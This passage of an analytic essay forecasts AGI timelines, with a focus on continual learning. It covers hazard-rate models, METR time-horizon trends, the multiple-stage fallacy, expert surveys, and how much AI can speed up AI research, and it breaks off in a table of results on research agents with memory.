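If research effort stops growing at the end of 2030, the five-year figures change little, because four of the five years come before then, but the effect is larger in later years. If the chance of a solution depends on hours of research, it is 22% a year while effort keeps growing, then falls to 20% in the first year without growth, 17% in the second and 10% in the sixth. Todd is right that the chance per year falls once growth stops, but on these assumptions it takes about six years to halve. It would fall faster if disappointed investors withdrew and effort shrank.

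Effort on one problem could also keep growing after effort across the whole field stops growing, if researchers move to it from other problems. That seems likely for continual learning if it becomes companies' main obstacle.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI capabilities, had access to Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026 for an investigation. It found no sign that algorithms, computation or data would seriously hold back progress over the following 12 months, but it wasn't confident in that conclusion, and its view of these limits had changed several times during the investigation (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026).

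### Does not knowing the date make AGI unlikely soon?

Yarrow Bouchard has argued that AGI is very unlikely within the next five to ten years, but that nobody can tell whether it is 30, 60, 90 or 120 years away, because progress in basic science is unpredictable. That unpredictability alone doesn't support the claim that AGI is very unlikely in the next five to ten years.

If we don't know even the order of magnitude of a wait, one way to represent this is to spread the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that every tenfold range is equally likely. If the wait for AGI is between 1 and 1,000 years, the ranges from 1 to 10, 10 to 100 and 100 to 1,000 years each get one third of the probability. AGI is then more likely to arrive within ten years (33%) than between 30 and 120 years from now (20%).

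The result depends on the range chosen. If the wait could be as long as 10,000 years, the chance within ten years falls to 25%. Giving every year from 1 to 1,000 the same probability puts the chance within ten years below 1%, but it also implies a 90% chance that AGI is more than a century away, which is a strong opinion about AI research rather than a neutral starting point.

Bouchard's two claims are still compatible. A hiker can see enough of the ground ahead to be sure that a mountain is more than a day's walk away, without knowing whether it is three days or twelve. A forecaster needs similar evidence about the next few years.

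By Bayes' rule, lowering the probability of AGI within ten years from 33% to 5%, which most people would call very unlikely, requires evidence about ten times as probable if AGI is more than ten years away as if it is closer. Several ordinary observations could together provide that much evidence. Bouchard's later figure, below 1 in 1,000 by the end of 2032, requires evidence about 400 times as probable if AGI arrives after 2032 as if it arrives by then.

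Evidence that a problem will take long enough to make near-term AGI less likely might be that nobody has a candidate method that works even on a small scale, or that well-funded attempts keep failing for the same reason. It might also be a step that can't go faster, such as training on tasks that each take a year. If AGI needs several solutions, that can also lower the chance of near-term AGI, by an amount that depends on how the problems are connected.

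Bouchard's main evidence was that language models had made no progress on any of the six problems. This is the right kind of evidence, but the claim has become hard to defend. Agents improve with practice on Continual Learning Bench, and GPT-6 Astra can learn an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than most people.

The long history of failure is also weak evidence against near-term AGI. Davidson finds that 64 years without AGI isn't surprising enough to lower the probability of AGI by 2036 below about 5%. A forecast that low has to come mostly from believing from the start that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years. He concedes that his method makes AGI look too likely in the near term, since it ignores how far AI was from AGI when he wrote in 2021. That favours Bouchard, though less than it did then.

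### How long comparable problems took

Mathematics has the best records of how long hard problems stay open. In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, a page from the research group AI Impacts, Bergal (2020) uses the dates when conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia were proposed and resolved to estimate what fraction remain open after a given time, allowing for those still unresolved. That fraction halves about every 117 years, which Bergal rounds to 100. The 117-year half-life implies a hazard rate of 0.6% a year and a 3% chance of a solution within five years.

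A constant hazard rate fits these conjectures well, so old ones were about as likely to be resolved in a given year as young ones. This counts against using *t* / (*T* + *t*) in mathematics, because that rule implies that a problem becomes less likely to be resolved in a given year as it ages.

The conjectures are a biased sample, however. A question answered within a month rarely gets a Wikipedia entry, and some conjectures are famous because they resisted proof for so long, so typical problems are probably quicker to solve. But people may also forget old conjectures that nobody ever resolved, which would make the half-life look too short. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* describes how OpenAI disproved a conjecture open since 1946, so a rate based on human mathematicians may no longer hold.

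Davidson considers conjectures the least informative of his four comparisons for AGI, although they have the best data. He puts more weight on ambitious technologies that an established scientific field has set out to build. He lists 11 that succeeded, with a median completion time of 75 years, and then adjusts for the failures the list leaves out. His cautious estimate is a 25% chance of success within 100 years of work, and his optimistic one is 50% within 50 years.

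He put the chance of AGI by 2036 at 4% if each calendar year counts as an attempt, 8% if an increase in research counts as one, and 15% if an increase in the computation used to train the largest system does. The last two figures are higher because research and computation were both growing unusually fast. His overall estimate was 8%, and he found anything from 1% to 18% plausible. By AGI he meant programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than the human would cost.

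Continual learning is one problem in a field that already has working products, huge budgets and quick experiments, and none of these comparisons closely resembles it. A 75-year technology project contains many individual problems, so its length is only a loose upper limit on how long one of them should take.

### From an idea to a working system

After researchers find an idea, they still need time to make it work. Researchers at Google published the Transformer in 2017, and OpenAI released the first GPT, a research model, a year later. ChatGPT, a product that millions of people used, came out in November 2022, about five years after the Transformer.

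Reasoning models took less time. OpenAI published research in 2023 on rewarding a model for each correct step of its reasoning, and released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. According to *AI is Racing Forward*, a late-2024 essay from Second Thoughts, the new training method had long been rumoured under the code names "Q*" and "Strawberry". About four months after o1's release, the Chinese company DeepSeek matched many of its results.

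Deep learning took much longer. Its main ideas date from the 1970s and 1980s, but researchers needed the computers and data of the 2010s to get strong results from them. An idea for continual learning might also need better hardware before it works, though companies can already test most methods on large models.

These examples are all ideas that worked, and each lag starts when the idea was already public. They therefore help most with a question that the age of the problem can't answer, which is whether someone has already had the right idea. Suppose it always takes three years to turn an idea into a working system. If the idea for continual learning is already in the literature, the system arrives within five years. If it isn't, someone has to find it within the next two, and the rule for a problem open for 37 years gives that a chance of 2/39, or 5%. A forecaster who thinks there is a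 30% chance that the idea already exists gets

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.05 ≈ 34%

Someone who is sure that it doesn't exist gets 5%. Rich Sutton thinks existing ideas can solve catastrophic forgetting, so he would presumably replace the 30% with a much higher number, at least for that part of the problem.

### Extending a measured trend

Some forecasters measure how fast AI is improving overall and extend the trend, instead of estimating how long each problem will take. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, where length is the time the task takes a skilled human.

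METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how this works. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person *d* hours is

1 / (1 + (*d* / *H*)ᵏ)

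where *H* is the 50% time horizon and *k* sets how steeply success declines as tasks get longer. When *d* equals *H*, the chance is one half.

A 50% horizon is based on average success across tasks, so a model's odds on a particular task of that length may be far from even. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks it always failed may require something it lacked altogether, which an average can hide.

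METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster from 2024. More recent estimates of the doubling time are close to four months. By May 2026 the best models had reached 16 hours, the longest horizon METR could measure reliably with the tasks it had. A working month is about 167 hours, or about 3.4 doublings from 16. Models would reach a month-long horizon in 13 to 14 months, in the summer of 2027, if each doubling took four months, and in about two years if each took seven.

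The trend also reflects past obstacles. Models in 2019 couldn't reason through a long problem or use tools, and developers solved both problems while the horizon kept doubling. If solving such problems is a normal part of the trend, a forecaster who extends it and then adds several years for continual learning counts the same kind of delay twice.

Bouchard objects to extending any trend without a theory of what causes it. The objection is stronger for long extrapolations than for short ones. People know roughly what has driven the trend, mainly more computation, training on reasoning and better harnesses. All three can probably continue through 2027, but they may not continue through the 2030s if Todd is right about the limits.

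Even the short-run pace is uncertain. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025), Ryan Greenblatt expected the horizon to double every 170 days for about two years. Starting from GPT-5's 2 hours and 17 minutes, that pace would have led to about seven hours by May 2026, less than half of what METR found. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks in between, but his forecast was clearly too low for this measure. According to Infobae, METR also estimates that by October 2026 Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-defined tasks as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR's plausible range is 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the published report.

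An extrapolation also assumes that each doubling is equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tests this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take people two minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes the progress of 2023 and 2024, when the best models made the easier increase, look less impressive. But the difference in difficulty doesn't explain why the horizon kept doubling at least as fast afterwards.

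### Higher success rates

A worker who fails half the time is rarely useful, so for most jobs a model's 80% horizon matters more than its 50% horizon, which is much longer. Greenblatt calculated that if horizons doubled every 170 days, models would reach month-long tasks at 80% success in about four years. This implies an 80% horizon of about 26 minutes in August 2025, roughly a fifth of GPT-5's 50% horizon. If the same ratio holds for a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, its 80% horizon is about three hours. Reaching a working month would take another 5.8 doublings. At four months each, that is 23 months, which moves the date from the summer of 2027 to the spring of 2028.

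Even an 80% success rate is far too low for a job such as checking invoices. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because that would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. If we extend the curve through the 50% and 80% points, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has a 99% horizon of about four minutes. This estimate is too rough to use as a measurement, but it suggests that reliability could remain an obstacle for years after the 50% horizon reaches a month, even if every horizon keeps doubling at the same pace.

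Greenblatt also expected a long wait after the 80% horizon reached a month. His median was about two more years until AI could do all the engineering in AI research, then three months to a year and a half until it could do the rest. He put the chance of fully automated AI research at 15% by the start of 2029 and 45% by the start of 2033.

### What the tasks leave out

A trend can be steady and still not lead to AGI if the tasks used to measure it don't require the missing ability. Second Thoughts compares this to a robot that wins Olympic gold in skiing, gymnastics, swimming and climbing. The robot seems close to winning everything, but it has never faced an opponent or worked with a teammate. The essay's examples for AI include turning around an underperforming team and writing a tightly plotted novel, which hardly anyone was testing because no model was ready for them.

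METR acknowledges much of this. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, and software can check most of the results. When people judge an agent's work as a whole, for example by asking whether they could use its code, performance drops substantially. METR expects horizons for different kinds of valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

In November 2026 METR published new tests designed to cover some of these gaps. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models do worse when a task requires judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI, its staff considered none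 of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Recent training has focused on checkable answers, which may explain the difference. If so, the horizon on checkable tasks could reach a month in 2027 while models' ability to choose a good research question improves much more slowly. The judgment tests are so new that nobody has a trend for them yet. Scores could stay at zero for years or rise as quickly as scores on ARC-AGI-3 did.

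Data from real workplaces also suggest slower progress. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam, compares METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google have released on their own staff's use of AI. Naam finds that the tasks AI completes there are much shorter than the trend predicts. At 80% success, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than it would have if it had followed METR's trend.

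Naam is right that real work is the better test, but four months is only about one doubling time, which is a short period for judging a trend. Staff also choose which tasks to give the AI, so if they hand over messier ones as models improve, the measured horizon can stay level. Naam also had little comparable data from Anthropic, the company whose progress METR found to be speeding up.

For continual learning, the most important gap is in how METR measures human working time. METR times people who are new to its tasks so that the comparison with AI is fair. An employee who has spent a year on a project would finish many of the same tasks sooner, and continual learning provides that advantage. Longer tasks partly make up for this, since finishing a month-long project requires remembering in the fourth week what went wrong in the first. A 167-hour horizon would therefore be good evidence that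 AI can learn within a single project, but much weaker evidence that it gets better at a job from one year to the next.

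## What happens when several obstacles are combined?

AGI might need solutions to all six of the problems on Bouchard's list. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum has suggested forecasting each missing capability separately, and guessed that most people who did so would then expect AGI later. They probably would, but part of that change could come from how they combined the separate forecasts.

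### Six problems with even odds

Suppose each of six problems has a 50% chance of a solution within ten years. If the problems are independent, so that solving one is no evidence about the rest, the chance of solving all six is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. If a single discovery would solve all six, and none can be solved without it, the chance is 50%.

Research as a whole might also go either fast or slowly, with equal probability. Say each problem has a 90% chance of a solution within ten years if research goes fast and a 10% chance if it goes slowly, which still averages 50%. The chance of solving all six is then

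0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.1⁶ ≈ 27%

Three forecasters could therefore agree on the probability of solving each problem and still give 1.6%, 27% and 50% for solving all of them. The table extends the example to longer periods, on the assumption that each problem's hazard rate stays constant and that a fast or slow field stays that way.

| How the problems are related | All six solved within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 50 years |
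|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1.6% | 18% | 83% |
| Research is fast or slow as a whole | 27% | 47% | 50% |
| One discovery solves all six | 50% | 75% | 97% |

Compared with independence, a shared pace makes success on all six problems much more likely within ten or twenty years but less likely within fifty. In a slow field, each problem has only a 41% chance of being solved within fifty years, and the chance for all six is about 0.5%. A real field could speed up during that time, so the 50% figure is probably too low. But when the same causes affect every problem, progress tends to be fast on all of them or slow on all of them, which makes both very early and very late dates more likely.

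### Why solutions tend to come together

Work on all six problems draws on the same money, chips and researchers. If investors lost interest in AI, progress on all of them would slow. The problems also share methods. When companies trained models to reason at length, the models got better at mathematics, programming and planning.

Some of the problems also overlap. A system that learned a new job from a handful of corrections would show progress on both continual learning and data efficiency. A forecaster who treats the two as independent obstacles counts much of the same difficulty twice.

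Other factors make the solutions less likely to arrive together. Researchers who work on learning from video can't spend the same hours on reliability, and a method that helps with one may not help with the other. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), particular abilities can emerge unpredictably even while overall performance improves steadily. For example, models became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step, rather than improving gradually as the models grew.

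The intermediate case therefore seems the most realistic, but nobody knows how closely progress on one of these problems tracks progress on the others, and the answer depends heavily on this. If the fast and slow chances were 70% and 30% instead of 90% and 10%, the 27% would fall to 6%.

### A forecast made of ten steps

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) applies this kind of multiplication to a real forecast. Ari Allyn-Feuer, who worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, who worked at OpenAI, wrote the paper for an Open Philanthropy contest. They define "transformative AGI" as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less and that companies have already deployed at scale. Each probability in the table assumes that the steps above it have succeeded.

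| Step | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 85% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than people | 40% | Not needed |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 75% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 90% |
| Chip and power production grows massively | 46% | 99% |
| Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% | 90% |
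| Delay that AI itself causes doesn't derail it | 90% | 95% |
| War doesn't derail it | 70% | 90% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | 95% |
| A severe depression doesn't derail it | 95% | 98% |
| **All steps** | **0.4%** | **41%** |

Only the first two steps are research obstacles in the sense of missing ideas, and together they have a 24% chance of success by 2043. Even if researchers were certain to complete both, the overall probability would rise only to 1.7%. Also removing regulation, war and the other possible derailments would raise it to 4.4%. Most of the pessimism comes from the cost of running AGI and the time needed to build robots, chip factories and power plants.

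The 0.4% is therefore not a forecast of when AGI will first exist. In the forum discussion of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, its authors explain the 60% as the chance of algorithms that can learn nearly any human task with realistic amounts of time and computation. That description is much closer to AGI as a capability, and the 60% makes AGI by 2043 more likely than not.

The 16% for running costs lowers the total the most. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second and is about 100,000 times more cost-efficient than the computers of 2023. They expect hardware to improve by a factor of 100 at most within 15 years. They are very unsure how much computation an AGI needs, so they combine their hardware forecast with a wide range of possible requirements.

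A commenter named Paul thinks existing AI already contradicts the comparison with the brain. He argues that, by the paper's numbers, matching the human visual system should take millions of times more computation than anyone has ever used, yet programs already match people on a range of visual tasks. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that they don't think AI has to simulate neurons precisely, and that a somewhat lower estimate of the brain's computation would raise the 16% by 10 to 20 percentage points. Even with a 20-point increase, to 36%, the final answer would still be below 1%.

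### The multiple-stage fallacy

Ten probabilities multiplied together nearly always give a small number, as the paper acknowledges. *Multiple-Stage Fallacy*, a page on the Alignment Forum, describes how this can go wrong in an election forecast. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump at most a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. He had divided the contest into six stages and given Trump at best even odds of passing each one. By late March Trump had passed four, and prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of the nomination, while Silver's odds for the two remaining stages implied at most 25%.

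Silver may have been right to start with a low number, but he was wrong to keep the odds for each of the last two stages at 50% even if Trump passed the first four, since a candidate who wins four times is probably stronger than he looked. Likewise, in the fast-or-slow example, if researchers solve four of the six problems within the ten years, research is almost certainly going fast. The chance that they also solve the other two in that period is then 81%, compared with 25% if the problems are independent.

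People's reluctance to give high probabilities makes the problem worse. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance of solving all six problems must give each one an average of about 82%, assuming the earlier ones are solved. If 82% feels overconfident and they put 50% on each instead, their combined estimate falls to 1.6% without any new evidence about AI. This could account for much of the delay that the forum contributor predicted.

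Multiplying the probabilities is mathematically correct if each one takes the earlier successes into account, so Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, goes too far when he concludes that nobody should use the method. A commenter on the forum also points out that companies routinely estimate sales this way, by multiplying the share of customers who move from each stage of a purchase to the next, and that the results are fairly good. But companies can measure those shares, while nobody can observe how often chip production grows fast enough in worlds that already have cheap AGI.

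Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected the objection. They say their steps cover different routes to AGI, though they assume it will run on semiconductor chips. They also say they estimated the probability of each step on the assumption that the earlier ones succeed. Their 46% for chips and power is therefore much higher than it would be without progress towards AGI. Their estimates of the risks of war and regulation are higher too, because they think AGI would alarm governments. As a further check, they apply the same framework to 2100 and get 41%.

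The result for 2100 shows that the framework can produce a high number, but not that the probabilities for 2043 are right. One commenter doubts that the adjustments went far enough. The paper puts the risk of a depression at about 10% over twenty years, close to the historical rate, although a world on the verge of cheap AGI would probably be growing unusually fast. The commenter also objects that the steps count only the harm an event could do, and thinks there is perhaps a 20% chance that an invasion of Taiwan would make transformative AGI by 2043 more likely. No step allows for that possibility.

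Paul's main objection is that success on one step can make up for a shortfall on another. If algorithms turn out ten times more efficient than expected, AGI needs fewer chips. If AGI is very capable, it can manage with worse robots. He compares the paper's method to estimating the chance that the sum of five uncertain quantities will be above average by requiring all five to be above average. That gives 1 in 32, though the right answer is one half if the quantities vary symmetrically.

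Allyn-Feuer and Sanders deny that they made this mistake, and their cost estimate lets better software offset worse hardware. But they still require the robots, the chips and the low running cost as separate steps, so the objection seems at least partly right. They and Paul both say their biggest disagreement is about how much AI will speed up its own development.

### Adding times instead of multiplying chances

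The paper's second step shows another weakness of asking whether each thing happens by a deadline. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give fast learning a probability of only 40%, partly because an AGI invented in 2038 would have a few years to learn nearly every human job. If researchers invented it in 2028, it would have fifteen years, and the step would hardly be an obstacle. A single probability has to average over these possible dates. Estimating how long each step takes and adding the times accounts for the dates directly.

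Suppose researchers have to close two gaps, one after the other, and each independently has an equal chance of taking two years or eight. The total is four years (25%), ten years (50%) or sixteen years (25%), so the chance of finishing within ten years is 75%. A forecaster who instead allowed five years for each gap and multiplied the chances of closing each in that time would get 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, because that method leaves out the cases where one gap takes two years and the other takes eight.

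The result also depends on whether the gaps are related. If they are either both quick or both slow, the total is four or sixteen years, and the chance of finishing within ten years falls from 75% to 50%. If researchers can work on both gaps at once, they finish within eight years, because the total time is just the time the slower gap takes.

The timelines supplement to *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, used this method as one of two ways to forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that does the programming in AI research much faster and more cheaply than the best human engineers. It started from the date when AI would reach the top of a benchmark of AI research tasks. It then added the time needed to close each gap between those tasks and real work at an AI company, such as handling large codebases and working without outside feedback, plus an allowance for unlisted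 gaps. A simulation repeatedly sampled the time needed for each gap and shortened it to account for help from AI.

The method makes assumptions visible, but there is little data on how long any of these gaps takes to close. In a June 2025 critique, the blogger titotal argued that the supplement's models lacked empirical and theoretical support. Titotal objected especially to the assumption that each doubling of the time horizon could come faster than the last. Under that assumption, the horizon becomes infinite on a fixed date, and the models predicted superhuman coders within a few years from almost any starting point.

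AI Futures replaced the supplement's two methods with a single model at the end of 2025. The new model mainly extrapolates METR's time horizon to the length AI Futures thinks an Automated Coder needs, and it simulates how computing power, researchers and AI assistance change the pace of progress. It relies less on separate guesses about each gap. But the required horizon is still a judgment about how much harder real work is than METR's tasks, so the same uncertainty is now in one number instead of several.

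### Every task or every occupation

Surveys give some evidence about how people forecast AGI when they consider it piece by piece. AI Impacts defines high-level machine intelligence as AI that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It defines full automation of labour as the point when machines *could be built* to do the work of any occupation better and more cheaply than humans. The medians of 2047 and 2116 mentioned earlier come from its 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers.

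AI Impacts defines full automation only by what machines could do, although Sarma and colleagues describe it as also requiring economic deployment. If respondents followed AI Impacts' definitions, slow adoption can't explain the 69 years between the two dates. The date when machines could do every occupation should then be no later than the date when they could do every task, because occupations consist of tasks.

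The newest survey in the series has the same inconsistency. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian-language news article, gives the medians as 2042 and 2098, which are still 56 years apart. AI Impacts says the reason isn't clear, though differences in definition and wording may explain part of the gap.

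One possible explanation is that people asked about every occupation think of the hardest one to automate, perhaps surgeon or judge, and give the date for that. People asked about machines that do every task may instead imagine a single general system. If this is right, breaking AGI into parts pushes forecasts decades later, as the forum contributor guessed. We can't determine from the surveys which of the two dates is closer to the truth.

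The wording matters much less for early dates. In the 2023 survey, respondents gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027 and of full automation by 2037, only ten years apart. The late medians also depend more on how analysts process the answers. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that each respondent gave only three combinations of a year and a probability. Analysts fit a curve to each person's three answers and then combine the curves, and both steps require judgment. If all three answers are below 50%, the person's median comes entirely from the curve.

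Respondents to the new survey also answered before most of the progress of 2025 and 2026, so it is less up to date than its publication date suggests. About 10% of the people AI Impacts contacted responded, and 1,580 respondents remained after it removed those it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, since those companies publish less and less at the conferences it sampled from.

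### Obstacles and routes that nobody listed

Leaving an obstacle off the list makes AGI look closer than it is, and including a problem that AGI doesn't need solved makes it look further away. For example, good notes and frequent retraining might stand in for continual learning. The table applies both corrections to the earlier example, with a 50% chance of solving each problem within ten years.

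| What AGI turns out to need | Independent problems | Research is fast or slow as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| All six listed problems | 1.6% | 27% |
| All six, plus four that nobody listed | 0.1% | 17% |
| Any five of the six | 11% | 44% |
| Any nine of the ten | 1.1% | 37% |

Adding four obstacles divides the estimate by 16 if the problems are independent, but lowers it only from 27% to 17% if they all depend on the same overall pace of progress. A field that solves six hard problems in ten years can probably solve a few more. Assuming that AGI can be reached with any one problem unsolved has a larger effect in this example, raising the estimate from 27% to 44%. With both changes the estimate is 37%, but it would be below 27% with more unlisted obstacles or fewer ways around unsolved problems.

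AGI might also arrive by a route that avoids several of the problems at once, such as using enormous amounts of computation in place of better ideas. In the forum discussion, one commenter gave an 80% chance that the methods of 2023 would produce AGI if someone could train a model with 10⁵⁰ operations. One of the paper's authors answered that the chance of success on the first try was 0.0%, to the nearest tenth of a percent. Nobody could build a computer powerful enough for that training run, but if the commenter is right, research ideas and computation can partly replace each other, and a forecast shouldn't require a fixed amount of each.

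*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, another post on the forum, describes the opposite error, in which someone makes an event seem too likely by listing many ways it could happen. If AGI could arrive by any of eight independent routes, each with a 10% chance, the chance that at least one works is 57%. If all eight depend on the same breakthrough, that chance could be as low as 10%.

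Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that a starting estimate depends heavily on how someone divides the future into scenarios. They list 20 scenarios without transformative AGI by 2043 and two with it, which would give a starting estimate of 9% if all were equally likely. They concede that another writer could list two without it and 20 with it, and start from 91%.

One way to check for this problem is to merge two related items on the list and see how much the answer changes. If continual learning and data efficiency count as a single problem with a 50% chance, the independent estimate for the whole list doubles from 1.6% to 3.1%, although nothing about AI has changed. The fast-or-slow estimate rises only from 27% to 30%.

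## Can AI shorten the research that remains?

Many people who expect AGI soon think AI itself will help solve the remaining problems. If AI lets researchers test more ideas and finish each test sooner, solving continual learning could take far fewer years than the problem's history suggests. AI already does part of AI research, but how much time it saves depends on the parts it may not speed up, such as waiting for experiments and judging which ideas are worth testing.

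### Can AI invent what it lacks?

Bouchard thinks AGI cannot invent itself, because people would first have to invent an AI system that can invent things. Bouchard also thinks anyone who sees that ability in current systems misunderstands them.

The first claim is true, but it doesn't rule out a speed-up, because AI systems weaker than AGI can help with the research. Engineers have long used one generation of computers to design the next. The *AI 2027* co-author who expected continual learning by the end of 2028 was likewise counting on AI programmers well short of AGI.

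A recent mathematical result is evidence against the second claim. In November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude supplied key steps in a proof that mathematicians had wanted since 1859. A professional mathematician who had worked on the problem credits the model with ideas he hadn't had himself.

A narrower version of Bouchard's objection is harder to answer. Suppose inventing a new learning method requires learning from months of failed experiments. An AI without continual learning couldn't do that, so it couldn't solve continual learning alone. But it could still write the code while people keep track of what failed. A missing ability therefore blocks AI from helping only if the research needs that ability and neither people nor software can supply it. The table gives a rough judgement for each of the six problems on Bouchard's list.

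| Missing ability | Does AI research need it? | What could stand in for it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from video | Hardly, because most of the work is code, text and numbers | Nothing needed |
| Reliability | Partly | Automatic tests and repeated attempts |
| Data efficiency | Partly, when each experiment is expensive and gives few results | Practice on many older experiments |
| Continual learning | Probably, in projects that last months | Full records, notes, or people who remember |
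| Hierarchical planning | Yes, in long projects | A researcher who sets the plan |
| Generalization | Yes, if the solution is unlike anything in the training data | A researcher who has the idea |

Bouchard's objection is most convincing for generalization. If solving that problem requires a concept that no current model could reach, people will have to find it, and AI can only speed up the surrounding work.

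### What a partial speed-up is worth

Suppose a research project would take ten years. Half of the time goes into work that AI makes ten times faster, such as programming, and the other half into work that stays the same, such as waiting for experiments. The first half shrinks from five years to six months and the second still takes five years, so the project takes 5.5 years and runs about 1.8 times faster overall. In general, if a share *f* of the work becomes *s* times faster, a project of *T* years takes

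*T* × ((1 − *f*) + *f* / *s*)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The table shows how the result changes with the share of the work that becomes ten times faster. The last column applies the simple rule to a problem that has been open for 37 years, counting each year of faster research as more than one ordinary year.

| Share of work made ten times faster | Speed of the whole project | Ten years become | Chance of solving continual learning within five years |
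|---|---|---|---|
| None | Unchanged | 10 years | 12% |
| 25% | 1.3 times faster | 7.75 years | 15% |
| 50% | 1.8 times faster | 5.5 years | 20% |
| 75% | 3.1 times faster | 3.25 years | 29% |
| 90% | 5.3 times faster | 1.9 years | 42% |

Once AI does its half of the work ten times faster, further speedups save little time. Even if that half took no time, the project would still take five years, only six months less. Halving the wait for experiments would save 2.5 years. A forecaster should therefore focus more on the work AI doesn't speed up than on how fast it writes code.

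The table also assumes that the speed-up begins today. If it begins in three years, people finish three years of work at the old pace, and the remaining seven years of work take 3.85 years, for a total of just under seven.

More programming help could also change how long researchers wait for results. They might design smaller experiments that answer the same question in a day, which would shorten the wait, or they might think of so many experiments that the queue for chips grows.

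### How much AI research AI does now

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. People still supervised this work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the estimate needs an independent check.

If the 26% of the work that Claude leads took no time and the rest didn't change, the whole would go only 1.35 times faster, and ten years of work would take 7.4. The true speed-up could be larger, because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, or smaller, if people spend much of the saved time on checking. The index doesn't measure how much sooner results arrive, because it counts only who does the work.

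OpenAI made a similar claim that month. In *Research acceleration* (2026), it announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the system and still set OpenAI's research priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) adds that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. A system that needs this much help can still save time, but a researcher has to be available to step in.

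OpenAI and Anthropic each measured their own progress, and both benefit if it looks fast. Among outsiders, Naam interprets OpenAI's data as showing slow progress on real tasks, while METR found faster progress at Anthropic on well-defined tasks.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on the less well-defined kind of research. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the researchers who had written the original papers rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, using GPT-5.6 Sol, gave similar results. Two papers are a very small sample, and researchers may judge work on their own topic harshly. Still, the results are roughly what we would expect if AI speeds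 up the engineering part of research and leaves the judgement to people.

### Do research agents need to remember?

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (November 2026) tests whether research agents work better when they remember earlier projects. This bears on Bouchard's objection, because if agents without lasting memory do research about as well as agents with it, a lack of continual learning won't stop AI from helping to solve continual learning.

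The study gives each agent a series of three to five related machine-learning problems and 30 minutes for each. In one series, the agent has to forecast readings from different traffic networks. In another, it has to find the equations behind noisy data, and most of the equations become simpler after a similar change of variables. The agent writes code, runs experiments, submits as many solutions as it likes, and picks one as final. It never sees its scores on the hidden test data. The datasets have neutral names, so an agent can't recognise a famous one and recall a known solution.

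Each agent works through the series twice, once keeping its conversation, files and results from one problem to the next, and once starting each problem without them. The weights don't change in either run.

The main measure is higher when an agent finds good solutions early. It averages the agent's best score so far over the full 30 minutes, counting the score as zero until the first valid solution. If one agent finds its first valid solution after five minutes and another after fifteen, and both solutions score 80 and are never improved, the agents average 67 and 40. The table shows how many points memory added, on a 100-point scale.

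| Agent | Gain in average score over the 30 minutes | Gain in final score |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 21.3 | 0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.9 | 7.6 |
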